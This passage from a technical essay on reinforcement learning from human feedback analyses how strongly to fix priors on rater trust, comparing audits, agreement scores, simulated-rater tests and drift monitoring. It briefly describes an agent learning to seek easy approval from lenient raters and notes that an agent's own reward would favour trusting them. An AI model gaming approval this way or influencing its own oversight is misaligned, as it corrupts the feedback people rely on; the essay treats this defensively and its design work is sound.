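| 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Infinite | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A harder choice arises when one strength has to serve both kinds of evidence. Suppose the careful raters are paid annotators whom the designer audits, while the lenient ones are ordinary users whom the learner judges by agreement. Moving from n0 = 20 to n0 = 200 raises the squared error for each annotator from 0.0017 to 0.0179 and lowers it for each user from 0.0954 to 0.0337. If *f* is the share of lenient users, the tight prior has the lower average squared error when

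*f* × (0.0954 − 0.0337) > (1 − *f*) × (0.0179 − 0.0017),

which is true once *f* exceeds about 21%. This threshold depends on the amount of data and the size of the bias.

| Lenient raters' score (true accuracy 0.60) | 10 verdicts each | 100 verdicts each | 1,000 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.70 | 88% | 93% | 95% |

In the first two rows, more data lowers the threshold because good evidence eventually corrects a tight prior, but more data does not remove the bias. More data also reduces the benefit of the tight prior. After 1,000 verdicts at a score of 0.95, the typical error for a lenient rater is 0.31 with the tight prior and 0.35 with the loose one. In the last row, the biased score equals the starting value, so the evidence does little harm for a tight prior to prevent.

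Squared error is also an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. If an audited careful rater and a lenient user with a score of 0.95 have 100 verdicts each, the log-odds rule gives the user 55% of their combined weight at n0 = 20 and 52% at n0 = 200. Their true accuracies would justify 16%. The tighter prior makes the user's trust value much more accurate, but it also lowers the careful rater's, so the division of weight hardly improves.

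### How much learning trust can gain

The cost of a tight prior depends on how much a system gains by learning who is reliable. In Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, a language model learns from annotators' labels and estimates a trust value *t* for each annotator at the same time. If there are *K* possible labels, the method assumes that

P(annotator's label) = *t* × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − *t*)/*K*.

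An annotator with *t* = 0 is guessing, and their labels have no effect on the model. The formula has no term that pulls *t* towards a chosen value. The table compares this method with equal weighting on four datasets with real annotators and one label per item, using a model with 250 million parameters. The table also includes two results from Shejole and colleagues, including the face-age result mentioned earlier.

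| Task | Raters | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face is older | Screened on obvious pairs | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Emotion in online comments | Trained, of similar quality | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| Which passage is harder to read | Crowd workers | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | Best and worst of a crowd | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Toxic comments | Best and worst of a crowd | 63.7% | 67.8% |
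| Personal attacks | Best and worst of a crowd | 84.7% | 92.4% |

The gains are small where someone has already screened or trained the raters, and larger where raters differ. An ordinary crowd would probably show smaller gains than the last three rows, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the known answers. For the two sets of Wikipedia comments, they took the 150 who agreed most and the 150 who agreed least. The advantage of learned trust also shrank when they kept several labels per item. On the three datasets with mixed crowds, it averaged 1.6 points over the best alternative, compared with 4.2 points over equal weighting with one label per item.

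The same researchers simulated three annotators answering multiple-choice questions, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. With a 780-million-parameter model, learned trust raised accuracy by an average of 17 points over five sets of questions, or 9 points without PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. On PIQA, accuracy rose from 26% to 76%. Ghiasvand and colleagues call the two weak annotators near-random, but an annotator who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions usually gives the reverse of the correct answer.

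Modelling reliability can also change how much weight a reward model gives to different qualities. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

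### The case for a looser prior

The main reason to let trust change is that raters differ in expertise. Updating trust slowly can do more harm than the error formula suggests, because the formula measures the error in trust at one moment, while the agent or reward model keeps learning from the raters as trust is still adjusting. Ghiasvand and colleagues varied the learning rate for trust while keeping the model's own learning rate fixed, again with one reliable annotator out of three.

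| Questions | Equal weights | Trust rate 0.01 | Trust rate 0.1 | Trust rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 46.3% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 65.6% |
| PubMedQA, biomedical (three options) | 40.6% | 37.0% | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| OpenBookQA, science (four options) | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 58.2% |

On the first two sets, updating trust at the slowest rate worked no better than ignoring differences between annotators, and may have been worse. The model learned from the bad labels before trust in the annotators who gave them could fall. Training lasted only 200 steps, so a slower rate might work in a longer run, but only if the model could unlearn what it had learned from those labels.

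Designers can also misjudge people. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various irrational habits and inferred what they wanted from their behaviour. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a more distant one. A learner that assumes the person can see both concludes that the distant reward is not much better. Similarly, a tight prior commits the learner to the designer's view of a rater, and more verdicts do little to correct that view.

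Overestimating a rater is also riskier than underestimating one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the coefficient that multiplies the difference between two scores in the rater-specific Bradley-Terry model. Under the true reward, the probability that a rater picks an output that is 2 points worse is 0.27 if the coefficient is 0.5, but only 0.02 if it is 2. A learner that overestimates the coefficient therefore takes one mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. Underestimating it for a good rater mostly makes the learner less confident, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

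They also found that a small amount of calibration data improved on a default value. They gave people known rewards to pursue, which serve the same purpose as audited items, and collected five responses to each of four rewards. In a study with seven people, the fitted coefficients improved learning from demonstrations, which a slippery control interface had made difficult. The coefficients did not harm learning from comparisons, where people were already nearly perfect. The method did not help in simulations of unrealistically optimistic or pessimistic people, because no single coefficient described them well. The evidence supports loosening the prior on trust when audited feedback is available, though seven people are a small sample.

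A tight prior can harm raters with minority views the most. Suppose a new rater starts at 0.50, as earlier advice for unknown accounts suggested, but is right 90% of the time. After 100 audited verdicts, the rater's trust is 0.83 at n0 = 20, which gives a weight of 1.61, and 0.63 at n0 = 200, which gives a weight of 0.55. The correct weight for 90% accuracy is 2.20. Accurate raters in a minority that gives few ratings are underweighted more, because they stay near the starting value for longest.

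A loose prior does not help raters with unusual preferences if their dissent is counted as error. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared human feedback with the verdicts of a committee of reward models and found low or no agreement on over 25% of the dataset. Some of this disagreement is probably human error, but a rater with unusual and considered preferences would also look unreliable by this test. *PrefMoE* (2026) found that a method designed to filter out corrupted labels gave little protection when annotators held different preferences. Its own method lets separate parts of the reward model learn separate patterns of preference. With the total number of comparisons held constant, this method had almost no advantage over a single-pattern model when there were 10 annotators, but a large advantage when there were 100.

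The designer has to decide what counts as a correct verdict before choosing how strong to make the prior. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether the target should be an average preference, a separate preference for each group or person, or a compromise that works across groups. If the target is the average, a reliable member of a minority will receive low trust even if the audits are perfect, and a looser prior would lower that trust faster.

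### The case for a tighter prior

A loose prior on trust helps only if the data contain information about reliability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a person's coefficient cannot be identified without a calibration reward. It also describes an early alternative from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which assumed that the labeller follows the reward model's formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This amounts to a fixed prior, since no evidence about a labeller changes the 90%.

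Trust is harder to estimate from yes-or-no feedback. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested their method with one reliable annotator among three. On questions with three or more options, it gave that annotator a trust value between 0.84 and 0.98. On PIQA, where questions have two options, it gave 0.28, although an accuracy of 90% corresponds to *t* = 0.80 in their formula. The method still ranked the annotators correctly, which was enough to improve training. But much of the feedback from chatbot users is approval or rejection, so a designer who needs accurate trust values should not rely on such estimates without audits.

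Learned trust can also do worse than equal weights. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran a version of the simulation in which all three annotators labelled every question. When they combined the labels with the Dawid-Skene model and trained the language model on the result, its accuracy averaged 24% over the five sets of questions, compared with 39% for equal weights and 53% for their own method. The unreliable majority had skewed the Dawid-Skene estimates. Their own method probably did better because the language model already contained some information about the answers, independent of the annotators. That advantage would disappear if the model made the same mistakes as the majority, and the simulations did not include such a bias.

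The choice of prior matters more under strong optimisation. Suppose both raters have given 100 verdicts, and the reward is the weighted share of raters who approve an output. The lenient rater approves good and bad outputs alike, so a good output's expected reward exceeds a bad one's by 0.80 times the careful rater's share of the weight. If training multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/0.1), the odds of a good output over a bad one grow by the factors below.

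| Prior strength | Trust learned from agreement | Trust learned from audits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 times | 590 times |
| 200 | 15 times | 160 times |
| Infinite | 55 times | 55 times |

Replacing 0.1 with 0.05 doubles the optimisation pressure and squares every factor. Fixed trust then does about 320 times better than the loose prior on biased evidence, up from 18 times. But the loose prior's advantage on audited evidence also grows, so strong optimisation is a reason for a tight prior only when the designer doubts the evidence.

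The last argument for a tight prior is that the effects of a loose one are harder to undo. Under a prior that is too loose, the agent may learn to seek easy approval, and lowering a rater's trust afterwards does not remove that behaviour. A designer who finds the prior too tight can recompute trust from the stored verdicts with a lower n0. However, the experiments with slow trust rates show that updating trust slowly can also do lasting damage if the starting weights give bad raters too much influence. A tight prior is therefore safe only when its starting values are tolerable, and the designer can improve them by auditing some raters before training begins.

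### Different strengths for different evidence

Most of these arguments for a tight prior apply to unaudited evidence, and most of those for a loose prior apply to audited evidence. A learner can treat the two differently by counting each audited verdict as a full observation and each unaudited verdict as a fraction of one. If n0 = 20, counting each unaudited verdict as a tenth of an observation has the same effect on unaudited evidence as setting n0 = 200, because only the ratio between the prior and the data matters.

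Suppose each rater has 100 verdicts that the learner compares with the generous reward model, and 20 audited verdicts. The careful rater gets 18 of the audited items right and the lenient rater gets 12.

| Rule | Trust in the careful rater | Trust in the lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| n0 = 20, all verdicts in full | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| n0 = 200, all verdicts in full | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| n0 = 20, agreements at one tenth | 0.75 | 0.71 |
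| n0 = 20, agreements ignored | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Only the last two rules put the raters in the right order. Ignoring agreement works best here because this reward model's verdicts are unrelated to merit. With a better reward model, agreement would provide some useful information, and giving it a fraction of its full weight, such as one tenth, would let the learner use that information without letting it outweigh the audits.

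Trust can also vary by subject. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four teachers, each with a different area of expertise in a control task. Asking the teacher with the most expertise on each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the final reward from 259 to 890 for walking and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. The second gain is less certain because results varied by more than 300 points between the five runs. The algorithm knew each teacher's expertise in advance, so a learner that had to estimate it would probably gain less. Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise, so no choice of teacher could make them reliable.

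Ghiasvand and colleagues estimated trust separately for each subject. They simulated three annotators who were each reliable on only one of three sets of questions, and learned nine trust values, one for each annotator on each set. With the largest model, accuracy rose from 54.9% with equal weights to 61.4%, close to the 64.8% achieved with correct labels. A single trust value per annotator could not have helped much, because all three had the same average accuracy. Liu and colleagues also criticize single values for this reason, and describe models in which reliability depends on the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

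Splitting the data by subject leaves fewer verdicts for each estimate, so each subject's trust needs its own prior. The rater's overall trust is a natural centre for that prior, and the earlier formula gives its strength. If a rater's accuracy is 0.75 overall, 0.95 on code and 0.55 on medicine, the best strength is about 0.148/0.04 = 3.7. If the accuracies on code and medicine are instead 0.80 and 0.70, the best strength is about 74, and separate estimates are hardly worth making.

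For outputs that could cause serious harm, the learner might estimate trust separately, using only audited verdicts on similar outputs, so that a rater cannot gain influence over medical advice by judging jokes well. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* models the cost of consulting each teacher, which would let a system reserve expensive, well-audited raters for these cases. A looser prior is more acceptable where people can quickly notice and reverse a bad result.

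The strengths in this table assume accuracies like those in the running example. A designer with better estimates should put them into the formula.

| Situation | Suggested prior | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audited verdicts, raters probably differ widely | n0 of about 2 to 10 | The starting guess is worth only a few real verdicts |
| Audited verdicts, raters already trained or screened | n0 of about 60 if accuracies differ by around 0.05, or equal weights | Learning trust adds little |
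| Only agreement, with a reward model that may be biased | Fixed trust | More data would not remove the bias |
| Both audited verdicts and agreement | n0 of 20 or less, with agreements at one tenth or less | Audits can correct trust without agreement overwhelming them |
| Audits for some raters, agreement for others | Separate strengths. If only one is possible, a tight prior above the threshold for lenient raters | The threshold is 21% in the main example, but it varies widely |
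| Accuracy varies by subject | n0 of about 4 per subject if accuracy varies by 0.20 either way, or about 75 if by 0.05 | Small differences do not justify splitting the data |
| Raters with minority views | A loose prior on audited items, after deciding whose preferences count | A low starting value would otherwise silence accurate dissent |
| Harm would be hard to undo | Fixed trust until audits on similar outputs are available, then a loose prior on those audits | Lowering trust later does not remove what the agent has learned |

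## Testing for drift and revising the prior

All these strengths depend on guesses about the raters and about the bias in the evidence. A designer can check these guesses before deployment by training the system with simulated raters, and after deployment by auditing real ones.

### A test with simulated raters

The test needs tasks with known answers, so that the designer can compute every rater's true accuracy. The designer adds a simulated rater who approves everything, trains the agent, and takes readings at fixed points, for example after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 verdicts per rater. Each reading covers trust, rater weights, true accuracy since the last reading, and the share of outputs that deserve approval. The designer needs to measure the simulated rater's accuracy again each time because it falls if the agent's outputs get worse. A second run without the simulated rater provides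 a baseline for output quality.

The system passes if the lenient rater never outweighs the careful one and the outputs stay about as good as in the baseline run. A short test can miss a failure. In the earlier example with separate priors of 0.90 and 0.60, the two raters were in the right order after 100 verdicts each but in the wrong order after about 158. The test should therefore cover at least as many verdicts as the most active rater will give before the next review. It also needs several runs with different random seeds. Even if ten out of ten runs pass, the failure rate could still be up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

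Simulated raters who answer at random are a poor substitute for lenient ones when testing a filter. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) added both kinds to a dataset of harmful-language ratings and a dataset of survey answers. The lenient raters always gave the most common answer. The researchers tried MACE, which models each rater's habits, and two filters based on agreement between raters. All three did better than removing nobody when the simulated raters answered at random. When the simulated raters were lenient, the agreement filters never did better than removing nobody. MACE found every lenient rater in the harmful-language dataset but did worse than removing nobody in the survey dataset. The real spammers the researchers could distinguish from honest raters also tended to give fixed answers.

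A harder test uses a rater who approves outputs at random but at the correct overall rate. In the running example, someone who approves 60% at random is right 52% of the time but has the same approval rate as a flawless rater. *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017) describes a similar test, in which simulated raters copied the overall distribution of labels. More than half received a reliability score of 0.2 or less, and none reached 0.6. To decide whether a system passes, a designer could set a similar ceiling on the scores it gives random raters.

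Three further versions of the test cover other situations. The limits are suggestions, and the designer should fix them before seeing any results.

| Simulated raters | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| Six lenient and four careful | The lenient raters' share of the weight stays below 60%, their share of the pool |
| One who is careful for 200 audited verdicts, then approves everything | Trust falls below 0.70 within 150 further audited verdicts |
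| One who is always right, among nine who make the same mistakes | Trust in the dissenter ends within 0.10 of true accuracy |

**A lenient majority.** With n0 = 20 and 100 verdicts scored by agreement with the generous reward model, the six lenient raters get 90% of the weight. Weights based on true accuracy would give them 22%. Voting does not solve this problem. When Jain and colleagues combined 14 AI judges by majority vote, the panel caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

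Simulated AI judges should also share many of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in panels built from a single Qwen3 model, and of about 0.66 to 0.71 in MiniMax panels. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), ten judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones when the correlation ρ is 0.95, and to about 1.4 when it is 0.70.

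Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, show the value of raising the share of bad raters in steps. They trained a model to predict simulated people's ratings from the scores of ten AI judges, and it explained about 57% of the variation. With random noise in 30% of the simulated people's ratings, it still explained over 50%. When half of these people rated consistently too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores, the figure fell below 40%. Making the judges too generous did little harm to the learned model, but those judges still ranked outputs correctly and the ratings it learned from were sound, so this did not test a judge that gives everything the top score.

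With a prior mean of 0.70 and n0 = 20, trust in a rater reaches 0.88 after 200 careful verdicts. If the rater then starts approving everything, an ordinary Beta update takes another 400 audited verdicts to lower trust to 0.70. If the learner discards 1% of its evidence with each one, about 100 are enough, but a system that audits one verdict in twenty would need 2,000 verdicts to get those 100 audits. If the learner instead uses agreement with the generous reward model as evidence, trust rises after the change, because the rater's agreement score goes from 0.57 to 0.95.

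Suppose nine raters make the same mistakes on 30% of outputs, and a tenth, an honest dissenter, makes none. The nine each have an average agreement of 0.97 with the rest of the pool, and the dissenter has 0.70, but on audited items the dissenter scores 1.00 and the others 0.70. Fleisig and colleagues found that their filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. When a disagreement is about values and no audit can settle it, a better pass criterion is that trust in the dissenter stays near its starting value.

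### How few audited items can help

Twenty audited items per rater are often enough to separate the careful rater from the lenient one. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.60 × 0.40/20) = 0.128,

so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60 differ by 0.30/0.128, or about 2.3 standard errors. This calculation relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for small samples. An exact calculation gives a similar answer. If errors are independent, a rater with accuracy 0.60 ties with or beats one with accuracy 0.90 in about 1.6% of such audits.

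Bad outputs provide most of the information about leniency. A careful rater who approves 10% of bad outputs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving three in a row. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend separately estimating sensitivity, the share of good outputs that a judge approves, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. They start with about ten good and ten bad items and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining audits. A rater who approves half of all bad outputs takes longer to identify. With ten bad items, that rater's approval rate is 2.2 standard errors from the careful rater's, and with twenty it is 3.1.

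The two rates also show how much a rater's verdicts reveal about quality. Lee and colleagues use them to recover the true share of good outputs:

(approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the careful rater this gives (0.58 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60, which is correct. For the lenient rater it gives 0/0, because that rater's verdict never depends on quality. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a "spammer score" based on the same fact.

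The denominator can be more useful than plain accuracy for comparing judges. Among Jain and colleagues' judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback. Adding those two rates and subtracting 1 gives a denominator of 0.37. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would have a denominator of 0.21. But because invalid feedback was rare, that judge would have the higher plain accuracy, 91% compared with Gemini's 82%.

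Very small audits need a correction. If a rater approves all ten bad outputs in an audit, the estimated specificity is zero and so is the usual standard error, as if the estimate were certain. Lee and colleagues add one imagined success and one imagined failure, which raises the estimate to 1/12. With the matching Beta(1, 1) prior, there is a 95% probability that the rater catches fewer than 24% of bad outputs.

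### What to monitor in use

Four signals can warn of drift after deployment. None can identify a lenient rater by itself.

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's share of the total weight | Influence is concentrating in a few raters | Deserved influence from undeserved |
| Link between trust gains and approval rates | Trust is going to those who approve most | Leniency from good judgement when most outputs are good |
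| Results with one rater removed | The system depends on that rater | A harmless rater from one of many similar lenient raters |
| Number of raters at a cap | Evidence keeps pushing against the limits | A wrong prior from biased evidence |

In the two-rater example, correct trust would give the careful rater 84% of the weight, but agreement-based trust gives the lenient rater 91%. A dashboard that showed only the larger share, and not which rater held it, would look much the same in both cases.

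The second signal is more specific. Under the generous reward model, a rater's score rises by 0.90 for each unit of approval rate. On audited items, the slope between the two raters is −0.71. But if 95% of outputs deserve approval, the audited slope becomes +0.36, because the lenient rater is then right more often. Comparing raters only on bad outputs avoids this problem. The signal also misses raters who approve the usual proportion of outputs for the wrong reasons, such as flattery.

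For the third signal, the designer can recompute the weighted verdicts on stored outputs without one rater, which takes much less compute than retraining. The designer needs audited items to tell whether removing the rater made the results better or merely different. With a lenient majority, removing one of the six lenient raters lowers the group's share of the weight only from 90% to 89%, so it helps to also leave out whole groups, such as everyone recruited from the same source.

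Counting the raters whose trust values have reached a limit is the least specific check. If trust must stay between 0.60 and 0.80, biased evidence and audits each push one of the two raters to 0.80 and the other to 0.60, so the count is two in either case. The system should record what each trust value would have been without the limits, and which evidence moved it.

A warning should usually lead to an audit before anyone removes a rater. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average ratings moved further from those of the honest raters.

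### When working conditions change a rater's judgement

A rater may also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may lead annotators to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a plan to test this hypothesis but have no results yet.

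Their model shows why averaging would not remove such a bias. If a share *f* of comparisons come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall probability rises by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured response an extra 0.12 points. If training multiplies probabilities by exp(reward/0.1), the odds of that response rise by a factor of 3.3.

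Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on held-out verdicts from the same people would not reveal the bias, because those verdicts contain it too.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features of the answers, such as how early validation appears and how much there is compared with practical advice. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. Its threshold is that the difference between answers to distress and neutral prompts must vary across stages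 by more than 0.3 standard deviations, after correction for multiple tests.

This audit examines the outputs of trained models, so even a positive result could not show that the raters were the cause. A designer with each rater's timestamped verdicts can check the raters more directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking for drift within a session and for simultaneous changes across raters, while controlling for topic, model version and instructions. Audited items make the check stronger. If a rater's accuracy is 0.90 in the first two thirds of a shift and 0.60 in the last third, the average of 0.80 hides the change. Twenty audited items from each period would separate the two accuracies by the same 2.3 standard errors as before.

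### Consistency is different from accuracy

Some raters may have no settled view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who gave similar items very different scores. They used PRISM, the collection of rated conversations, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Both use a 100-point scale, and the researchers called two scores for similar items inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

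| Dataset | Pairs of similar items | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% |

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs it was 54.9%. Some of the differences may also be justified, since only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller pool had the same prompt, response and model. In those 44, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and that in another 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot.

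PluriHarms also compared prompts that made the same request in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons, which came from only three pairs of prompts.

Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within one type of harm with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and found that it had a correlation of −0.65 with harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and excluding the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The measure is imperfect because one type of harm can include both mild and severe prompts, which a discerning rater should score differently.

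Leniency and inconsistency can be correlated, but they are separate properties. A rater who approves everything gives the same verdict every time, while a careful rater who makes independent mistakes 10% of the time repeats an earlier verdict on the same item with probability 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82.

| Rater | Repeats own verdict | Accuracy | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
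| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Approves 60% at random | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that designers could weight raters by consistency, but they acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a rater can apply an unusual interpretation consistently. If designers used only this rule, it would also favour the lenient rater over the careful one.

The check is still cheap and useful for finding raters who answer at random. The researchers recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating audited items would let the same verdicts measure both consistency and accuracy. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency,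 so they are a poor basis for separate priors.

### Telling a wrong prior from biased evidence

When the evidence keeps moving trust away from its starting value, either the prior or the evidence may be wrong. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for conflict between the two. The test slightly strengthens the prior, then separately strengthens the evidence, and checks how the estimate responds. If the estimate is sensitive to both changes, the prior and the evidence probably conflict.

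Suppose the lenient rater has a prior of Beta(140, 60) and has agreed with the generous reward model 95 times out of 100, so that trust is 0.783. Squaring the prior density lowers trust to 0.751, and counting the evidence twice raises it to 0.825. These shifts are about 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations, well above Kallioinen and colleagues' warning threshold, which corresponds to roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

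The test cannot show whether the prior or the agreement score is wrong. A rater who got 95 out of 100 audited items right would produce the same numbers, and the prior would then be wrong. The designer can find out by comparing the rater's accuracy on audited items with both the prior mean and the agreement score. A fixed trust value never triggers the warning, because evidence does not change it.

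| Rater | Audit result | Chance of a result at least this far from 0.70, in the same direction, if 0.70 is right | The same for the agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 of 20 | 23% | 3 in a million (score 0.95) |
| Careful | 18 of 20 | 3.5% | 0.2% (score 0.57) |

For the lenient rater, the audit fits the prior but contradicts the agreement score, so the designer should correct or discount the agreement score and keep the prior unchanged. For the careful rater, the audit casts doubt on both the prior and the agreement score. Loosening that rater's prior while still using agreement as evidence would make the trust estimate worse, because it would fall towards 0.57.

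Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear. In one of their examples, a prior meant to be weak turned out to be strong for one variable because of the scale of the data, so they corrected it. They add that the change might not have been appropriate if someone had deliberately based the prior on earlier knowledge.

### Who may change the prior

A sensible rule is to have one person propose a change and another approve it, with neither rewarded for the agent's approval ratings. Staff on duty can suspend a rater at once, but they should wait for an audit before raising trust in any rater. An audit to confirm a change should use new items, because if a designer checks 50 accurate priors at a 5% threshold, two or three will look wrong by chance, and a second sample will clear most of them.

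The record of each change should include the old and new means, strengths and caps, the reason for the change, the audited items used, and who proposed and approved it. It should also state what the designer expects to happen and what result would lead them to reverse the change. Keeping the raw verdicts lets anyone recompute trust under the old prior. After a change, the designer should repeat the simulated-rater tests, because a looser prior may fail a test that the old one passed.

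The agent's own reward should have no part in the decision. The careful rater gives an average reward of 0.16 and the lenient rater 1.00, so if the lenient rater has a share *w* of the weight, the agent's average reward is

0.16 + 0.84*w*,

which is highest when the lenient rater has all the weight. Anyone who chose between priors by comparing the reward they produced would therefore choose the one that trusts the lenient rater most. User approval has the same flaw as a criterion, as the GPT-4o update showed. An agent may still flag a rater for review, but people should choose the audited items and make the change, using quality on those items as the measure of success.
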